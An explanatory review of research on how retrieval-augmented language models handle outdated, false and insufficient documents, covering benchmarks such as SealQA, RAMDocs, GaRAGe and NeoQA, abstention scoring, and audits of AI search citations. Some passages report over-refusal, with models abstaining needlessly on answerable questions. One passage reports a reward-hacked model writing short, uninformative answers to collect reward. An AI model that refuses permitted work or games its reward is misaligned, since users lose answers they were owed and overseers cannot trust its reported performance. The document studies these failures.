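| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.0 | 51.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 26.4 | 49.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 16.7 | 40.3 |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since released newer models. On the SealQA questions alone, the best result was 56.2 percent, by Gemini-3.1-Pro.

The researchers then traced the causes of the two leading models' failures. For GPT-5.4, 88.9 percent of the failures involved a mistake in using the pages, and 27.8 percent involved the query or the retrieval. For Gemini-3.1-Pro, the shares were 100 and 23.1 percent. Some failures had both causes. Most of the mistakes in using the pages were cases of distraction, though misreading became more common on the harder questions.

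These percentages and the reported significance tests imply only 18 failures for GPT-5.4 and 26 for Gemini-3.1-Pro. In 13 of GPT-5.4's 18 failures, the search had found everything the model needed. These counts are enough to conclude that distraction was a bigger problem than retrieval for these two models, but not to say by how much.

The result also depends on a good search tool. GPT-5.4 scored 70.1 percent with OpenAI's own search, but only 41.0 percent with Tavily, a commercial search service for AI systems, and 36.1 percent with DuckDuckGo. Both of these lower scores are below the 48.6 percent it reached without search. Gemini-3.1-Pro also used OpenAI's search, because Google's does not let users inspect its results. Hu and colleagues did not report what caused GPT-5.4's errors with the weaker tools. Retrieval may well be the larger problem there.

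Before tracing the failures, the researchers set aside cases in which the answer key or the grading was wrong. In 76 percent of the answer-key errors, the fact had changed since the answer was written, and in another 10 percent the gold page no longer supported the answer. Questions about changing facts need regular updates so that models aren't marked wrong for giving current answers.

### Adding different kinds of distractor

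Live search results change from day to day, so Hu and colleagues also built a test with fixed documents. They first examined two earlier benchmarks of this kind, LongSeal and HoH (built from old and new versions of Wikipedia articles). In both, nearly all the distractors are older than the gold documents. A model can therefore get the right answer by choosing the newest document, without assessing any document's content.

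The new test uses the same 144 questions but adds distractors that make this shortcut fail. To find pages with the wrong scope, the researchers had a language model change one condition in the question, such as "worldwide" to "in the United States", and search for real pages that answered the altered question. They preferred pages newer than the gold document. They also put new dates on old pages and had a language model fabricate pages by changing names or numbers in gold documents.

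| Documents added to the gold ones | GPT-5.4-mini (%) | Qwen3.8-27B (%) | GLM-4.7-Flash (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8 | 70.1 | 64.2 |
| Up to 20 outdated | 64.6 | 63.9 | 56.8 |
| Up to 10 outdated and 10 with the wrong scope | 55.6 | 61.8 | 51.4 |
| Up to 10 from that mix, 5 old with new dates and 5 fabricated | 43.1 | 43.1 | 34.8 |
| The same documents without their web addresses | 34.0 | 34.7 | 28.6 |

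GPT-5.4-mini, which now has successors, lost 6.3, 15.3, 27.8 and 36.8 percentage points as the distractors became more varied and harder to identify. A benchmark with only outdated distractors would have shown just the 6.3-point loss.

The number and position of the documents do not seem to explain the decline. In a separate check on 64 of the questions with outdated distractors, GPT-5.4-mini scored between 57.8 and 60.9 percent with the gold document at the beginning, middle or end. It scored 62.5 percent with five distractors and 57.8 percent with 20. Neither difference was statistically significant, but 64 questions are too few to reliably detect an effect of a few points.

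Some of the errors have nothing to do with distractors. GPT-5.4-mini failed on 29 percent of the questions even when given only the gold documents, perhaps partly because the researchers kept the original answer keys, including some answers they knew were wrong.

The test had only 144 questions, so the size of some drops in score is uncertain. For GPT-5.4-mini, adding pages with the wrong scope lowered the score by 9.0 points more than outdated pages alone, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 16.7. For Qwen3.8-27B, the difference was only 2.1 points. The false documents had a much clearer effect on all three models. Hu and colleagues had spent their budget of about 700 dollars, so they could not afford to add questions or run the controlled test on larger models such as GPT-5.4.

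Some questions may also have become unanswerable. If a fabricated page contradicts a genuine one and neither shows its source, a reader may have no way to tell which is right. Two people could identify the correct answer to all 30 questions they checked, but Hu and colleagues concede that others may be ambiguous.

### What filtering recovers

Hu and colleagues tried three ways of handling the documents before the model answers. One reranks them, as many search systems do, and passes on the top ten. The rank depends on how well a document matches the question, multiplied by a weight for its age:

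$$w = 2^{-(\Delta/365)^2}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the document's age in days at the end of the year the question refers to. A one-year-old document gets half weight, and a two-year-old document gets a sixteenth. An old page with a new date gets almost full weight, and so does a recent page with the wrong scope. Reranking did not help GPT-5.4-mini under any of the four conditions.

Filtering worked better against false documents. The model first reads all the documents and lists the ones worth keeping, then answers from those.

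| Distractors | GPT-5.4-mini, direct (%) | GPT-5.4-mini, filtered (%) | Qwen3.8-27B, direct (%) | Qwen3.8-27B, filtered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outdated | 64.6 | 62.5 | 63.9 | 64.6 |
| Outdated and wrong scope | 55.6 | 52.8 | 61.8 | 58.3 |
| With false documents, sources shown | 43.1 | 57.6 | 43.1 | 59.0 |
| With false documents, sources hidden | 34.0 | 43.1 | 34.7 | 43.1 |

For GPT-5.4-mini, filtering recovered about half of the loss when the sources were visible and a quarter when they were not. It did not help with pages that had the wrong scope. The paper gives two incompatible sets of results for GLM-4.7-Flash with filtering, so it is unclear whether filtering helps weaker models. The third method, in which the model extracted a candidate answer from every document and then compared the candidates, was not reliably better than answering directly.

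Hu and colleagues conclude that models can judge documents but do not fully use this ability unless asked. Part of the gain may simply come from the wording of the prompts. The filtering prompt tells the model to remove untrustworthy information, while the direct-answer prompt mentions only dates and relevance. A developer could add the warning to the direct-answer prompt and see how much of the gain remains before paying for a second call.

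### Dates, source names and author labels

A model that cannot check a claim may judge a document by its date or its source. To measure this, Hu and colleagues swapped dates and web addresses between documents without changing the text. Accuracy fell by 7.3 percentage points when they swapped the dates of the gold and outdated documents, and by 23.6 points when they swapped the web addresses of the gold and false ones.

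They take this as evidence that models judge documents by surface signals instead of content. But the prompt includes an instruction to order conflicting values by date, so a model that relies on a wrong date is following instructions. The false documents also have addresses such as "totally-real-news.info". After the swap, the gold document has that address, and a careful person might distrust it too. The experiment shows how much the answer depends on correct labels. This matters in practice because anyone who republishes an old page can change its date, and someone running a real deceptive site would choose a more respectable name.

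Labels can affect a model's citations even when they don't indicate reliability. In *Evaluation of Attribution Bias in Generator-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Large Language Models*, Abolghasemi, Azzopardi and colleagues (2024) told models whether a human or a language model had written each document. For each question, exactly one of the retrieved documents contained the answer. In the arrangement below, people had written that document, and Llama 3 had reworded all the others. The researchers ran the questions both with the true labels and with the labels reversed.

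| Model | Citations to the answer document, labeled human (%) | Citations to the answer document, labeled LLM (%) | Correct answers, labeled human (%) | Correct answers, labeled LLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 66.1 | 60.3 | 77.6 | 75.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.9 | 44.8 | 79.0 | 76.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.4 | 44.0 | 77.4 | 77.2 |

The citation columns give citation precision, here the share of an answer's citations that go to the document containing the answer. All three models had higher citation precision when that document was labeled "human". The bias ran in the same direction when a language model had in fact reworded the document, so the label caused it rather than the style of the text. Overall, Abolghasemi and colleagues report that the labels changed citation quality by 3 to 18 percent.

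The labels had much less effect on the answers. Mistral-7B was right equally often under both labels but cited the answer document less precisely under one of them. This fits van Dort and Heuss's suggestion that models may produce citations partly independently of their answers. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024 and are obsolete, and newer ones may react differently.

### Large losses or hardly any

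*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) reports that distractors lower the performance of reasoning models by up to 80 percent. Hu and colleagues write that the same distractors reduce accuracy on SealQA by only about 1 percent. The data support both figures, but each comes from a single model with an extreme result.

Lee and colleagues added noise to 11 datasets that cover question answering over documents, reasoning, social bias and the use of software tools. The noise consisted of random documents, unrelated chat histories, or "hard negatives", which look relevant but do not help with the question. They summarized each model's 11 scores with a harmonic mean, so one very low score can make the result low even if the others are high.

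The model that lost 80 percent was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model from early 2025. Its harmonic mean fell from 32.4 to 6.3 with hard negatives. Most of that drop comes from a test of tool use in online retail, where the model's score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The ordinary average of its 11 scores fell from 48.5 to 26.8, a loss of 45 percent.

The results on SealQA alone vary widely between models:

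| Model | No distractors | Random documents | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 64.4 | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 60.4 | 51.2 | 41.4 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.4 | 53.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 52.8 | 41.2 | 31.7 |

The figure of about 1 percent given by Hu and colleagues fits only Gemini-2.5-Pro, the strongest model that Lee and colleagues tested, which lost 0.5, 0.8 and 1.6 points with the three kinds of noise. Across all seven models in the study, hard negatives lowered SealQA scores by an average of 13.9 points, so the figure is wrong as a general description of this noise.

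Gemini-2.5-Pro was not robust on every dataset. On MultihopRAG, whose questions each require several news articles, hard negatives reduced its score from 84.0 to 33.0, while GPT-OSS-120B's score fell only from 77.0 to 72.4. How well a model resists distractors on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how well it resists them on another.

The scoring also understates the harm from distractors. For benchmarks that normally report accuracy, Lee and colleagues instead estimate the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, using eight attempts unless the benchmark specifies another number. A model that is right half the time has a 99.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. If distractors cut its accuracy per attempt to 25 percent, that chance would still be 90 percent. The score would fall by about 10 points, while a user who asks once would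 see accuracy fall by 25.

Training can make models more resistant to misleading documents. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on examples with added noise. With hard negatives, its harmonic mean rose from 24.6 to 31.5 when the reward depended only on the final answer, and to 33.4 when the model was also rewarded for picking out the helpful information. Changing the prompt hardly helped, and fine-tuning on worked examples made this model worse.

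### Company documents that disagree

In tests with public facts, a model can sometimes reject a false document because it learned the correct fact in training. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using invented facts about companies. Its July 2026 benchmark, DRQA, has 568 questions, and the tested models answered none of them correctly without documents.

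One question asks for the food waste reduction rate of a grocery chain, Lee's Market, as of the second quarter of 2024. The correct document gives 8 percent. A false one might give 15 percent, with a casual hedge such as "pretty sure" or "last I heard". An outdated one gives the figure for an earlier period in a confident tone. Each question comes with either five documents (one correct, one false, one outdated and two irrelevant) or ten (one correct, two false, two outdated and five irrelevant).

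Li and colleagues also propose a way of generating answers that favors the most promising document. It requires no training. Before the answer begins, the model reads each document $d_i$ separately and says whether it contains enough information to answer the question. The probability of "yes", relative to "no", is the document's score $q_i$. Then, for each token $t$ of the answer, the model predicts the next token from each document separately. A second score, $c_{i,t}$, is high when the prediction from document $i$ clearly favors a few tokens. The method adds the two scores and finds the documents with the highest and the lowest total. It then adjusts the prediction from the full set of documents:

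$$z_t = z_t^{\text{all}} + \epsilon_t \left( z_t^{\text{best}} - z_t^{\text{worst}} \right)$$

Each $z$ is a list of scores for the possible next tokens. The factor $\epsilon_t$ is the gap between the two documents' totals, capped at 1, so the adjustment is strongest when one document looks much better than the other.

| Model | 5 documents, ordinary (%) | 5 documents, adjusted (%) | 10 documents, ordinary (%) | 10 documents, adjusted (%) |
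|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 11.44 | 16.73 | 7.39 | 12.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 17.78 | 21.48 | 10.56 | 13.03 |
| Phi-3-medium | 14.96 | 20.25 | 10.92 | 12.32 |

The adjusted method beat ordinary generation and four rival methods for every model here, but all the scores are still very low. They fall below what a system would score by discarding the irrelevant documents and choosing among the rest at random, which would find the correct document a third of the time with five documents and a fifth of the time with ten.

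Some of the answers marked wrong are arguably good. An LLM judge grades only the first sentence of each answer and marks it wrong unless it commits to the correct value. When asked about an employee's response to a phishing exercise, Qwen3.5-2B began by saying that the documents disagreed. The judge marked this wrong, although a user might well prefer it to a confident guess. Li and colleagues did not compare the judge's verdicts with human ones.

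The benchmark also gives the models little basis for choosing the current document. The prompt omits the documents' dates, and no correct document includes its own date in its text. In the sets of ten, at least 786 of the 1,136 outdated documents and 441 of the 1,136 false ones include theirs. A model therefore cannot find the newest document by comparing dates. A system tuned to this benchmark could also learn to discount any document that includes its date. The remaining clues are the hedges in the false documents and the period mentioned in the question.

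Most of the benefit comes from scoring whether each document is sufficient to answer the question. Removing that score lowered Qwen3.5-2B's performance by 6.34 points with five documents, while removing the score for individual tokens made almost no difference. False and outdated documents also appear to contain an answer, so this check probably helps mainly by excluding irrelevant documents.

The gains were often below one point on four standard question sets with little conflict between documents. The method took 1.2 to 2.5 times as long as ordinary generation and requires access to the model's token scores. All three models are small and have newer successors.

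### Questions with more than one right answer

Documents can disagree without any of them being wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth. One document gives 1963, for the basketball player, and another gives 1956, for a professor of the same name. A third document gives 1998, which is false. A good answer includes the first two years, matches each to the right person, and leaves out the third.

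The RAMDocs benchmark has 500 questions, with an average of 2.2 valid answers and 5.5 documents per question. Between one and three documents support each valid answer. Up to two more contain a false answer, which the researchers created by replacing the correct one in a real page, and up to two are irrelevant. Because the support is uneven, a model that picks the majority answer will drop valid answers that appear in only one document. The best ordinary system, using Llama-3.3-70B from late 2024, got an exact-match score of only 32.6 out of 100.

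Wang and colleagues propose assigning each document to a separate copy of the model. Each copy answers only from its own document, so a single document about the professor is not lost among several about the basketball player. Another copy combines the answers and explains its choice. The first copies then see this summary and may defend or revise their answers, for a limited number of rounds. On a benchmark of ambiguous names, the method scored 11.4 percentage points higher than an earlier system that filters documents. On RAMDocs, its score fell less than that of ordinary RAG as the support became more uneven, but Wang and colleagues still see a large gap to close.

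Synthetic conflicts like these can be easier to detect than real ones. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) describes a Chinese-English benchmark built on RAMDocs and a related method that extracts an answer from each document and groups the answers. The method beat a single call to a language model on the original version, but a program that extracted answers with fixed rules scored perfectly. When the researchers rewrote the documents to remove the telltale wording, the method did worse than the single call, mainly because it could no longer extract the answers reliably.

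## Tests in which the documents do not contain the answer

Most tests with misleading documents also include a document that gives the correct answer. In practice, a search may find no such document, and a system meant to stay grounded should then abstain.

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call retrieved text sufficient if it allows a plausible answer to the question. "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to say which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille makes the text sufficient. The answer need not be true, so an outdated document can be sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro applied this definition correctly to 93 percent of 115 test cases. It then labeled the text insufficient for 55.4 percent of a sample of MuSiQue questions, although that benchmark supplies 20 passages with each question.

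### Four outcomes

| | The system answers | The system abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Documents sufficient** | Useful if the answer is right | The user misses an answer that was there |
| **Documents insufficient** | Unsupported, even if true | Correct abstention |

Unsupported answers are often true. Joren and colleagues report that leading models of 2024 answered correctly 35 to 62 percent of the time when the text was insufficient. They want a model to answer whenever the documents and its parametric knowledge are enough together, so they would not want a system to suppress all these answers. The answers are still hallucinations under the definition used here. A general assistant can reasonably give such an answer if it says where the answer comes from, but users of a system that searches a company's own files will assume that the answer comes from the files.

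### How scoring rewards guessing

Suppose two systems are asked the same 100 questions, and the documents contain enough information to answer 70 of them. One system always answers, and the other often abstains. Assume that the documents support any correct answer to those 70 questions.

| | Guessing system | Careful system |
|---|---|---|
| Documents sufficient: right / wrong / abstains | 63 / 7 / 0 | 60 / 4 / 6 |
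| Documents insufficient: right / wrong / abstains | 9 / 21 / 0 | 1 / 4 / 25 |
| **Accuracy (right answers)** | **72** | **61** |
| Right answers minus wrong ones | 44 | 53 |
| Supported right answers minus all other answers | 26 | 51 |

The guessing system scores higher on accuracy because an abstention gets no more credit than a wrong answer. It scores lower once the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 0.55 points, and the gap is much larger if lucky answers are also penalized.

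Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, work out when guessing pays. They use "hallucination" for a plausible falsehood, and their tests supply no documents. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs $L$ points and an abstention earns 0, a model that is right with probability $p$ can expect $p - (1-p)L$ points from answering. This is positive when

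$$p > \frac{L}{1+L}$$

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1, the model should answer only when it is more than 50 percent sure, and with a penalty of 3, only when it is more than 75 percent sure.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models, both of which now have successors, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, and abstained on 52 percent. The older model has the higher accuracy, but a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would give the newer one the higher score.

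Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. When they did this on SimpleQA, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 (all since superseded) abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four still had negative scores, so each would have scored higher by never answering. A single penalized score can therefore favor a useless system that never answers, so a benchmark also needs to report how often a system abstains when it could have answered.

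### Passages labeled by people

*GaRAGe* (Sorodoc, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) reports both rates. Its benchmark has 2,366 questions and more than 35,000 passages, most from the web and the rest from private collections such as company emails and financial filings. Professional annotators labeled 31.2 percent of the passages as answering the question, 26.4 percent as related information, 7.8 percent as outdated, 8.0 percent as unknown and 26.6 percent as irrelevant. They then wrote long answers that cited relevant passages. For 427 questions the passages were not good enough, and the annotators wrote that no answer was possible.

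| Model | Abstained when it should (%) | Abstained when it should not (%) | Attribution F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.1 | 2.3 | 58.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 27.2 | 2.3 | 55.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25.3 | 1.4 | 58.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 21.5 | 1.2 | 50.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 15.2 | 0.4 | 58.9 |
| Nova Micro | 7.0 | 0.3 | 58.9 |

These models date from 2024 and are obsolete. GPT-4o correctly abstained more often than the others, but it still answered about 294 of the 427 questions it should have declined.

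Attribution F1 measures how closely a model's citations match those in the human answer, not whether they are correct. A model loses points for citing a passage that supports the claim if the annotator cited a different one. The two models with the best F1, 58.9 percent, cited many passages. One of them, Nova Micro, found 75.8 percent of the annotators' sources, but only 48.2 percent of its own citations matched theirs. It also almost never abstained, so a good attribution score does not show that a model abstains when it should.

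Models did worse on time-sensitive questions and on private sources. Sorodoc and colleagues also measured the share of answers that address the question adequately and are fully supported by relevant passages. Amazon's Nova Pro, which led on this score, reached 51.7 percent on fast-changing topics and 65.3 percent on static ones, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 46 percent on both. Nova Pro reached 52.3 percent on questions about private collections and 64.4 percent on web questions. For GPT-4o, the gap between private and web questions was 16 points. Private collections also yielded fewer relevant passages (47.8 percent for the emails, compared with 85.6 percent for broad web topics), which may explain much of the difference.

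### Too little caution or too much

Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates of abstention in *LIT-RAGBench*, which includes 60 questions that a model should decline to answer. They wrote 54 of these in Japanese about invented companies, products and people, and translated them into English. They made these 54 unanswerable by removing the relevant documents and leaving others on similar subjects. Of the other six, three come with contradictory documents and three with a text that breaks off.

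| Model | Abstention accuracy, Japanese / English (%) | Needless abstention, Japanese / English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.0 / 96.7 | 14.8 / 37.0 |
| GPT-5 | 90.0 / 93.3 | 3.7 / 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 / 88.3 | 0.0 / 9.3 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 78.3 / 86.7 | 3.7 / 1.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 / 83.3 | 20.4 / 22.2 |

All five models have successors. In Japanese, Claude Sonnet 4 leads GPT-5 by three questions out of 60. The difference in needless abstention is larger, at 20 English questions out of 54 compared with five. Llama-3.1-8B abstained needlessly more often than most models but was the worst at abstaining when it should have, so its abstentions probably reflect difficulty with the questions rather than caution.

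These rates are far above those in GaRAGe, possibly because most of the models are newer, the questions have short answers, and the prompt told the models to say so if the evidence was missing. But in tests of small models, *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) found that such instructions failed when a passage contained a planted wrong answer.

How often GPT-4o refuses to answer depends heavily on the test. *RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) used language models to add flaws, such as a missing fact or an ambiguity, to answerable questions and their passages. In the single-document version, GPT-4o failed to refuse in only 4.3 percent of the cases that called for it, but it refused more than 60 percent of the answerable questions. In GaRAGe, the same model seemed too willing to answer. RefusalBench probably encourages refusal, because its prompt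 offers a list of refusal codes and even its answerable questions contain slight flaws that a competent reader could resolve.

RefusalBench also requires models to give the right reason for refusing. On this stricter measure, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 73.0 percent with single documents but 36.1 percent with several. The best model with several documents, DeepSeek-R1, scored 47.4 percent. Both models now have successors.

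### Training models to abstain

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, use retrieved documents to decide which answers to reward. For each training question, they collected up to ten web pages in advance. The model writes several answers, a program finds the eight most relevant extracts for each, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, looks for contradictions:

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the extracts contradict nothing in the answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

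An answer loses the whole reward for a single contradiction. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it receives the full reward. A second term penalizes the model for departing from its original behavior. When this penalty was too weak, the model learned to get rewards by writing very short, uninformative answers.

The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model with newer successors. VeriScore, the competing reward, depends on the share of an answer's claims that the documents support.

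| | Before training | Contradiction reward | VeriScore reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in long answers (%) | 61.9 | 37.5 | 40.6 |
| Wrong answers, PopQA (%) | 71.2 | 26.8 | 43.6 |
| Wrong answers, GPQA (%) | 50.0 | 28.3 | 41.1 |
| Average of ten skill tests | 61.6 | 62.2 | 59.6 |
| AlpacaEval (general helpfulness) | 54.7 | 53.9 | 42.2 |

After training, the model abstained on 55.2 percent of the questions in PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and on 27.5 percent of those in GPQA, a multiple-choice test. The share of correct answers fell from about 20 to 18 percent on PopQA and from about 49 to 44 percent on GPQA. The trained model would therefore rank below the original on accuracy, although it made far fewer errors. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after).

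The ten tests also cover skills such as following instructions, mathematics and programming. Chen and colleagues stopped training if the model lost more than 10 percent on any skill test, which limited the losses that could appear in the results. They apparently did not apply this rule to the model trained with VeriScore, which lost 23 percent on AlpacaEval.

Here, too, "hallucination" means a false claim. The trained model received no documents in these tests, so they show that it learned to abstain when its parametric knowledge was insufficient, but not that it learned to do so when a search failed. The reward also gives full marks to claims that none of the extracts mention, so a RAG system trained this way could still add such claims to its answers.

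*Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering* (2026) describes training a model on each question with supporting, conflicting and unhelpful documents. The model learned to abstain when the search had missed the answer, and its accuracy did not measurably fall when the documents supported an answer. It is still unclear whether the model can also learn to recognize evidence that is relevant but incomplete.

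### Invented news with a missing fact

*NeoQA* (Glockner, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests question answering with incomplete evidence, using the invented news that Buchmann and Gurevych also used to study citations. GPT-4o wrote 15 timelines of ten events each, with fictional people and organizations, and 1,800 articles about these events. To avoid retelling real events, it proposed several incompatible continuations of each story, and one was chosen at random.

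In one timeline, Selvia Renek publishes an investigation that spreads under the hashtag #SourcingScandal. In a later article, Renek questions whether a new certification program is robust enough. The model must identify what the investigation's author questioned about the program. Without the article that links Renek to the hashtag, it should choose "unanswerable" from the seven options. Another version of the question has the false premise that Renek questioned the program's cost. A third is about a detail that no article mentions.

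| Model | Both facts present (%) | A fact missing (%) | False premise (%) | Unmentioned detail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 79.4 | 41.7 | 38.6 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.3 | 44.9 | 42.8 | 32.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (sample) | 88 | 25.3 | 15 | 15 |
| Phi-3-medium | 79.7 | 16.6 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 79.8 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

All five models are obsolete. The last three columns show how often they correctly chose "unanswerable", which random guessing would do 14.3 percent of the time. Four models with similar scores on answerable questions differed enormously on the rest. Glockner and colleagues therefore combine accuracy on answerable questions ($a$) and unanswerable ones ($u$) in a harmonic mean:

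$$\text{ADTScore} = \frac{2au}{a+u}$$

A model that always abstains or never abstains scores 0. With questions about time spans included, Qwen2.5-32B scored highest, at 53.2, while Phi-3-mini scored 12.9, below the 14.3 for random guessing.

Models were worst at abstaining when the article with the answer was present but the one linking it to the question was missing. In 70 to 91 percent of these errors, depending on the model, they answered as if nothing were missing. Buchmann and Gurevych found a similar problem in citations, which often left out the linking document.

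A model can't already know the answers to questions about invented events, but it can still guess them. Without seeing the articles, GPT-4 Turbo picked the right answer from four options for 53.6 percent of the questions that combine two facts, about twice the rate of chance. Glockner and colleagues suspect that the wording contains clues because a similar model wrote it. GPT-4 Turbo did no better than chance on questions about time spans, where the options are numbers of days.

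### Questions that the documents answer only in part

Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and who designed it, and the retrieved passages give only the date. The first sentence of the answer gives the date and cites the right passage. The system can then stop, state that the passages do not name the designer, or invent a name.

| What follows the date | ALCE citation recall | ALCE citation precision |
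|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| "The documents do not name the designer." | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| "A London firm designed it." (no citation) | 1/2 | 1/1 |

The answer that ignores half the question gets a perfect score. The answer that says the documents don't name the designer loses half its recall because its second sentence has no citation, so it scores no better than the answer that invents a name. Counting expected facts, as TREC does, would penalize the first answer for the omission but would not reward the second for acknowledging the gap, since neither names the designer.

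Prompts can also fail to cover partial answers. *MTRAG-UN* (Rosenthal, Katsis and colleagues, 2026) tests models on conversations in which 28 percent of the tasks are unanswerable or only partly answerable. Its prompt includes an instruction for when the documents contain no answer, but none for when they contain part of one. Most models did worse on unanswerable questions, although GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-V3, which now have successors, did fairly well because they often replied that they did not know.

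Partial evidence can also make a model more likely to guess the rest. In *CLADE*, Rayeed, Stewart and Ma (2026) asked models which disease a drug treats and gave them passages that named only a broader group of diseases. Three models from 2024, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, abstained less often with these passages than with passages that named neither the disease nor its group. The difference was 13.8 percentage points after adjustment for how the models answered without a passage. About half of the extra answers were wrong.

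To test whether the group's name was responsible, Rayeed and colleagues took passages that named the disease and either replaced its name with the group's or deleted the sentence. Models abstained 17.4 points less often after the replacement. Instructing models to abstain when the passage named only a broad category did not solve the problem. However, these questions were multiple choice. When the models had to write their own answers, none gave the exact disease from such a passage, so the list of options may have prompted some of the guesses.

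A scorer could apply the four outcomes to each part of a question. In the bridge example, an answer that gives the date and abstains on the designer would then earn credit for both parts. This requires splitting the question first, as a prompt in *Three Sides of Retrieval* (2026) does. The prompt tells a language model to list what a complete answer must contain, mark each item as covered, partial or missing, and write new searches for the gaps. But the model marks an item as covered if the answer gives substantive information about it, so an invented designer could be marked as covered unless the scorer separately checks for support in the documents.

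## Errors found in public AI search services

To audit a public AI search service, researchers send questions to the live product, save its answers and the pages they cite, and compare the answers with those pages. They don't choose the documents, as they would in a controlled test. Companies change these products often, so an audit describes a service only as it was when it was tested.

### Six kinds of visible error

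In March 2025, Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* described the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's test of eight AI search services. The testers gave each service excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. According to Search Engine Land's *AI search engines often make up citations and answers*, more than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained invented or broken links.

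Other examples come from BBC/EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), for which journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded answers about the news. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) audits AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) audits these summaries for medical questions.

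| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Invented or dead link | Gemini and Grok 3 often gave addresses that led to error pages. |
| Link to a different page | Asked whether Elon Musk made a Nazi salute, Gemini credited Radio France but linked to a *Telegraph* video with none of the information in its answer. |
| Page silent on the claim | An AI Overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head. None of the cited pages contained this advice. |
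| Page contradicting the claim | An AI Overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon. According to a cited page, the craft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. |
| Copy instead of the original | Services in the Tow Center's test cited syndicated or copied versions of news articles. |
| No citation | Gemini attributed a claim about Musk to a Wikipedia page but gave no link to it. |

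A reader notices a dead link on opening it, but finding out that a claim has no support takes much longer because the reader has to check every page cited for it. A copied article may support the claim but lack corrections the publisher made later. In the Radio France case, even the right link would not have made the answer correct, because Gemini presented a satirical segment as fact.

### Google's AI Overviews in spring 2026

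From 13 March to 21 April 2026, Xu and colleagues collected trending searches in 19 categories each day and entered them into Google from a US location, using a fresh browser each time. Of 55,393 searches, 7,583 (13.7 percent) produced an AI Overview. Searches worded as questions produced one 64.7 percent of the time, and other searches 9.5 percent of the time.

A program saved each overview and the text of the pages it cited. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split the overviews into single claims and compared each claim with all the pages that its overview cited. It gave 98,020 claims one of five labels:

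| Label | Meaning | Share of claims (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6 |
| Vague | The support is broader or less specific than the claim | 4.4 |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with one another | 1.4 |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7 |
| Omitted | The collected text does not address the claim | 7.0 |

Xu and colleagues count the last three labels as unsupported, which gives a total of 11.0 percent. Contradictions or conflicts account for 4.1 percentage points and omissions for 7.0.

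Some of these decisions are debatable. One overview dated the film *Good Grief* to 2024, as Netflix does, while *The Hollywood Reporter* gives 2023. The claim counts as unsupported, although a citation to Netflix would be correct. The "vague" label, by contrast, is too lenient. An overview gave 10:30 p.m. as the scheduled end of the 2026 Oscars, and this counts as supported even though the only page with that time was about the 2025 ceremony. If all vague claims counted as unsupported, the total share of unsupported claims would be 15.4 percent.

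The audit also measures groundedness in the cited pages rather than citation correctness. The judge checks each claim against all the pages cited in an overview, so a claim supported by one page passes even if its own citation points to another. The share of incorrect citations could therefore be higher than 11 percent.

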